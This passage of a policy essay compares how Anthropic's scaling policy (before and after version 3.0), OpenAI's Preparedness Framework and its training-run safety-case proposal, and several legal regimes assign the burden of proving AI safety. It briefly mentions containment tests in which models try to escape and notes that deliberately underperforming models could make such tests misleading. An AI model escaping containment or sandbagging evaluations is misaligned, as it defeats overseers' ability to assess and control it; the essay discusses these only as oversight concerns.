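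The audit is also annual, so a developer could release a model months before any auditor looks at the evidence for it.

### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

The first frontier safety policies went further than this in one respect, by setting conditions under which a developer would halt development if its safeguards were insufficient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these conditions.

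Before 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply the stricter safeguards. This is why Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model needed them.

For some thresholds, the policy required more than better security. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a commitment, apparently from Anthropic's policy, to develop "an affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. If Anthropic couldn't implement the necessary safeguards, it was supposed to restrict the model and pause further training. Under a footnote, however, the company might accept weaker safeguards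 if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, gave competition a much larger role. Anthropic now publishes safety roadmaps and the risk reports that METR has reviewed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still produces the evidence, but failing to prove safety no longer leads to a pause by itself.

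This follows from the argument that a careful company gains little by stopping while a reckless one continues. It also makes the burden of proof depend on what rivals have built, so two models with identical test results could be treated differently. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and later in 2026 it delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but outsiders can't hold it to a pause it never promised.

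### OpenAI's thresholds and its proposal on training

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

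In practice, OpenAI has sometimes acted before the evidence was conclusive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold as one reason for strengthening its safeguards. The company also chose to keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes its aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

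In September 2026 OpenAI proposed making this a rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal is therefore much less firm about how convincing the documentation must be than about whether it must exist.

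The procedure that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* has strengths. A colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to answer. Senior leaders responsible for research, safety and science then review the case, and any of them can veto the run, though people who read the same documents at the same company may all make the same mistake. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem could invalidate the case. The procedure partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI companies write safety cases only after they have built the model.

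By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, though their failure to escape would be weak evidence that the containment works if the models were deliberately underperforming.

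OpenAI has also called for similar rules across the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, which come from its internal code. A company could therefore be the only one able to tell when it must prove its safeguards are adequate. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

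| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII: disparity | Claimant | More likely than not | Claimant loses |
| Title VII: business necessity | Employer | More likely than not | Employer loses |
| Title VII: better alternative | Claimant | More likely than not | Employer keeps the practice |
| New York Local Law 144 | Employer, through an auditor | No pass mark | Employer may keep using the tool |
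| US drug approval since 1962 | Manufacturer | Tests show safety, and substantial evidence shows effectiveness | No sale |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risks acceptable under the developer's own criteria | Developer must not proceed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Compliance with the Act and its framework requirements | Release need not wait for the audit |
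| Anthropic before version 3.0 | Anthropic | Model sufficiently below the threshold | Stricter safeguards, or a pause if Anthropic lacks them |
| Anthropic since version 3.0 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement of the risk | No automatic pause, and competitors' progress counts |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | OpenAI decides, sometimes as a precaution |
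| OpenAI's training proposal | Training team, with a dissenting report | A case that every senior reviewer accepts | Any reviewer can stop the run |
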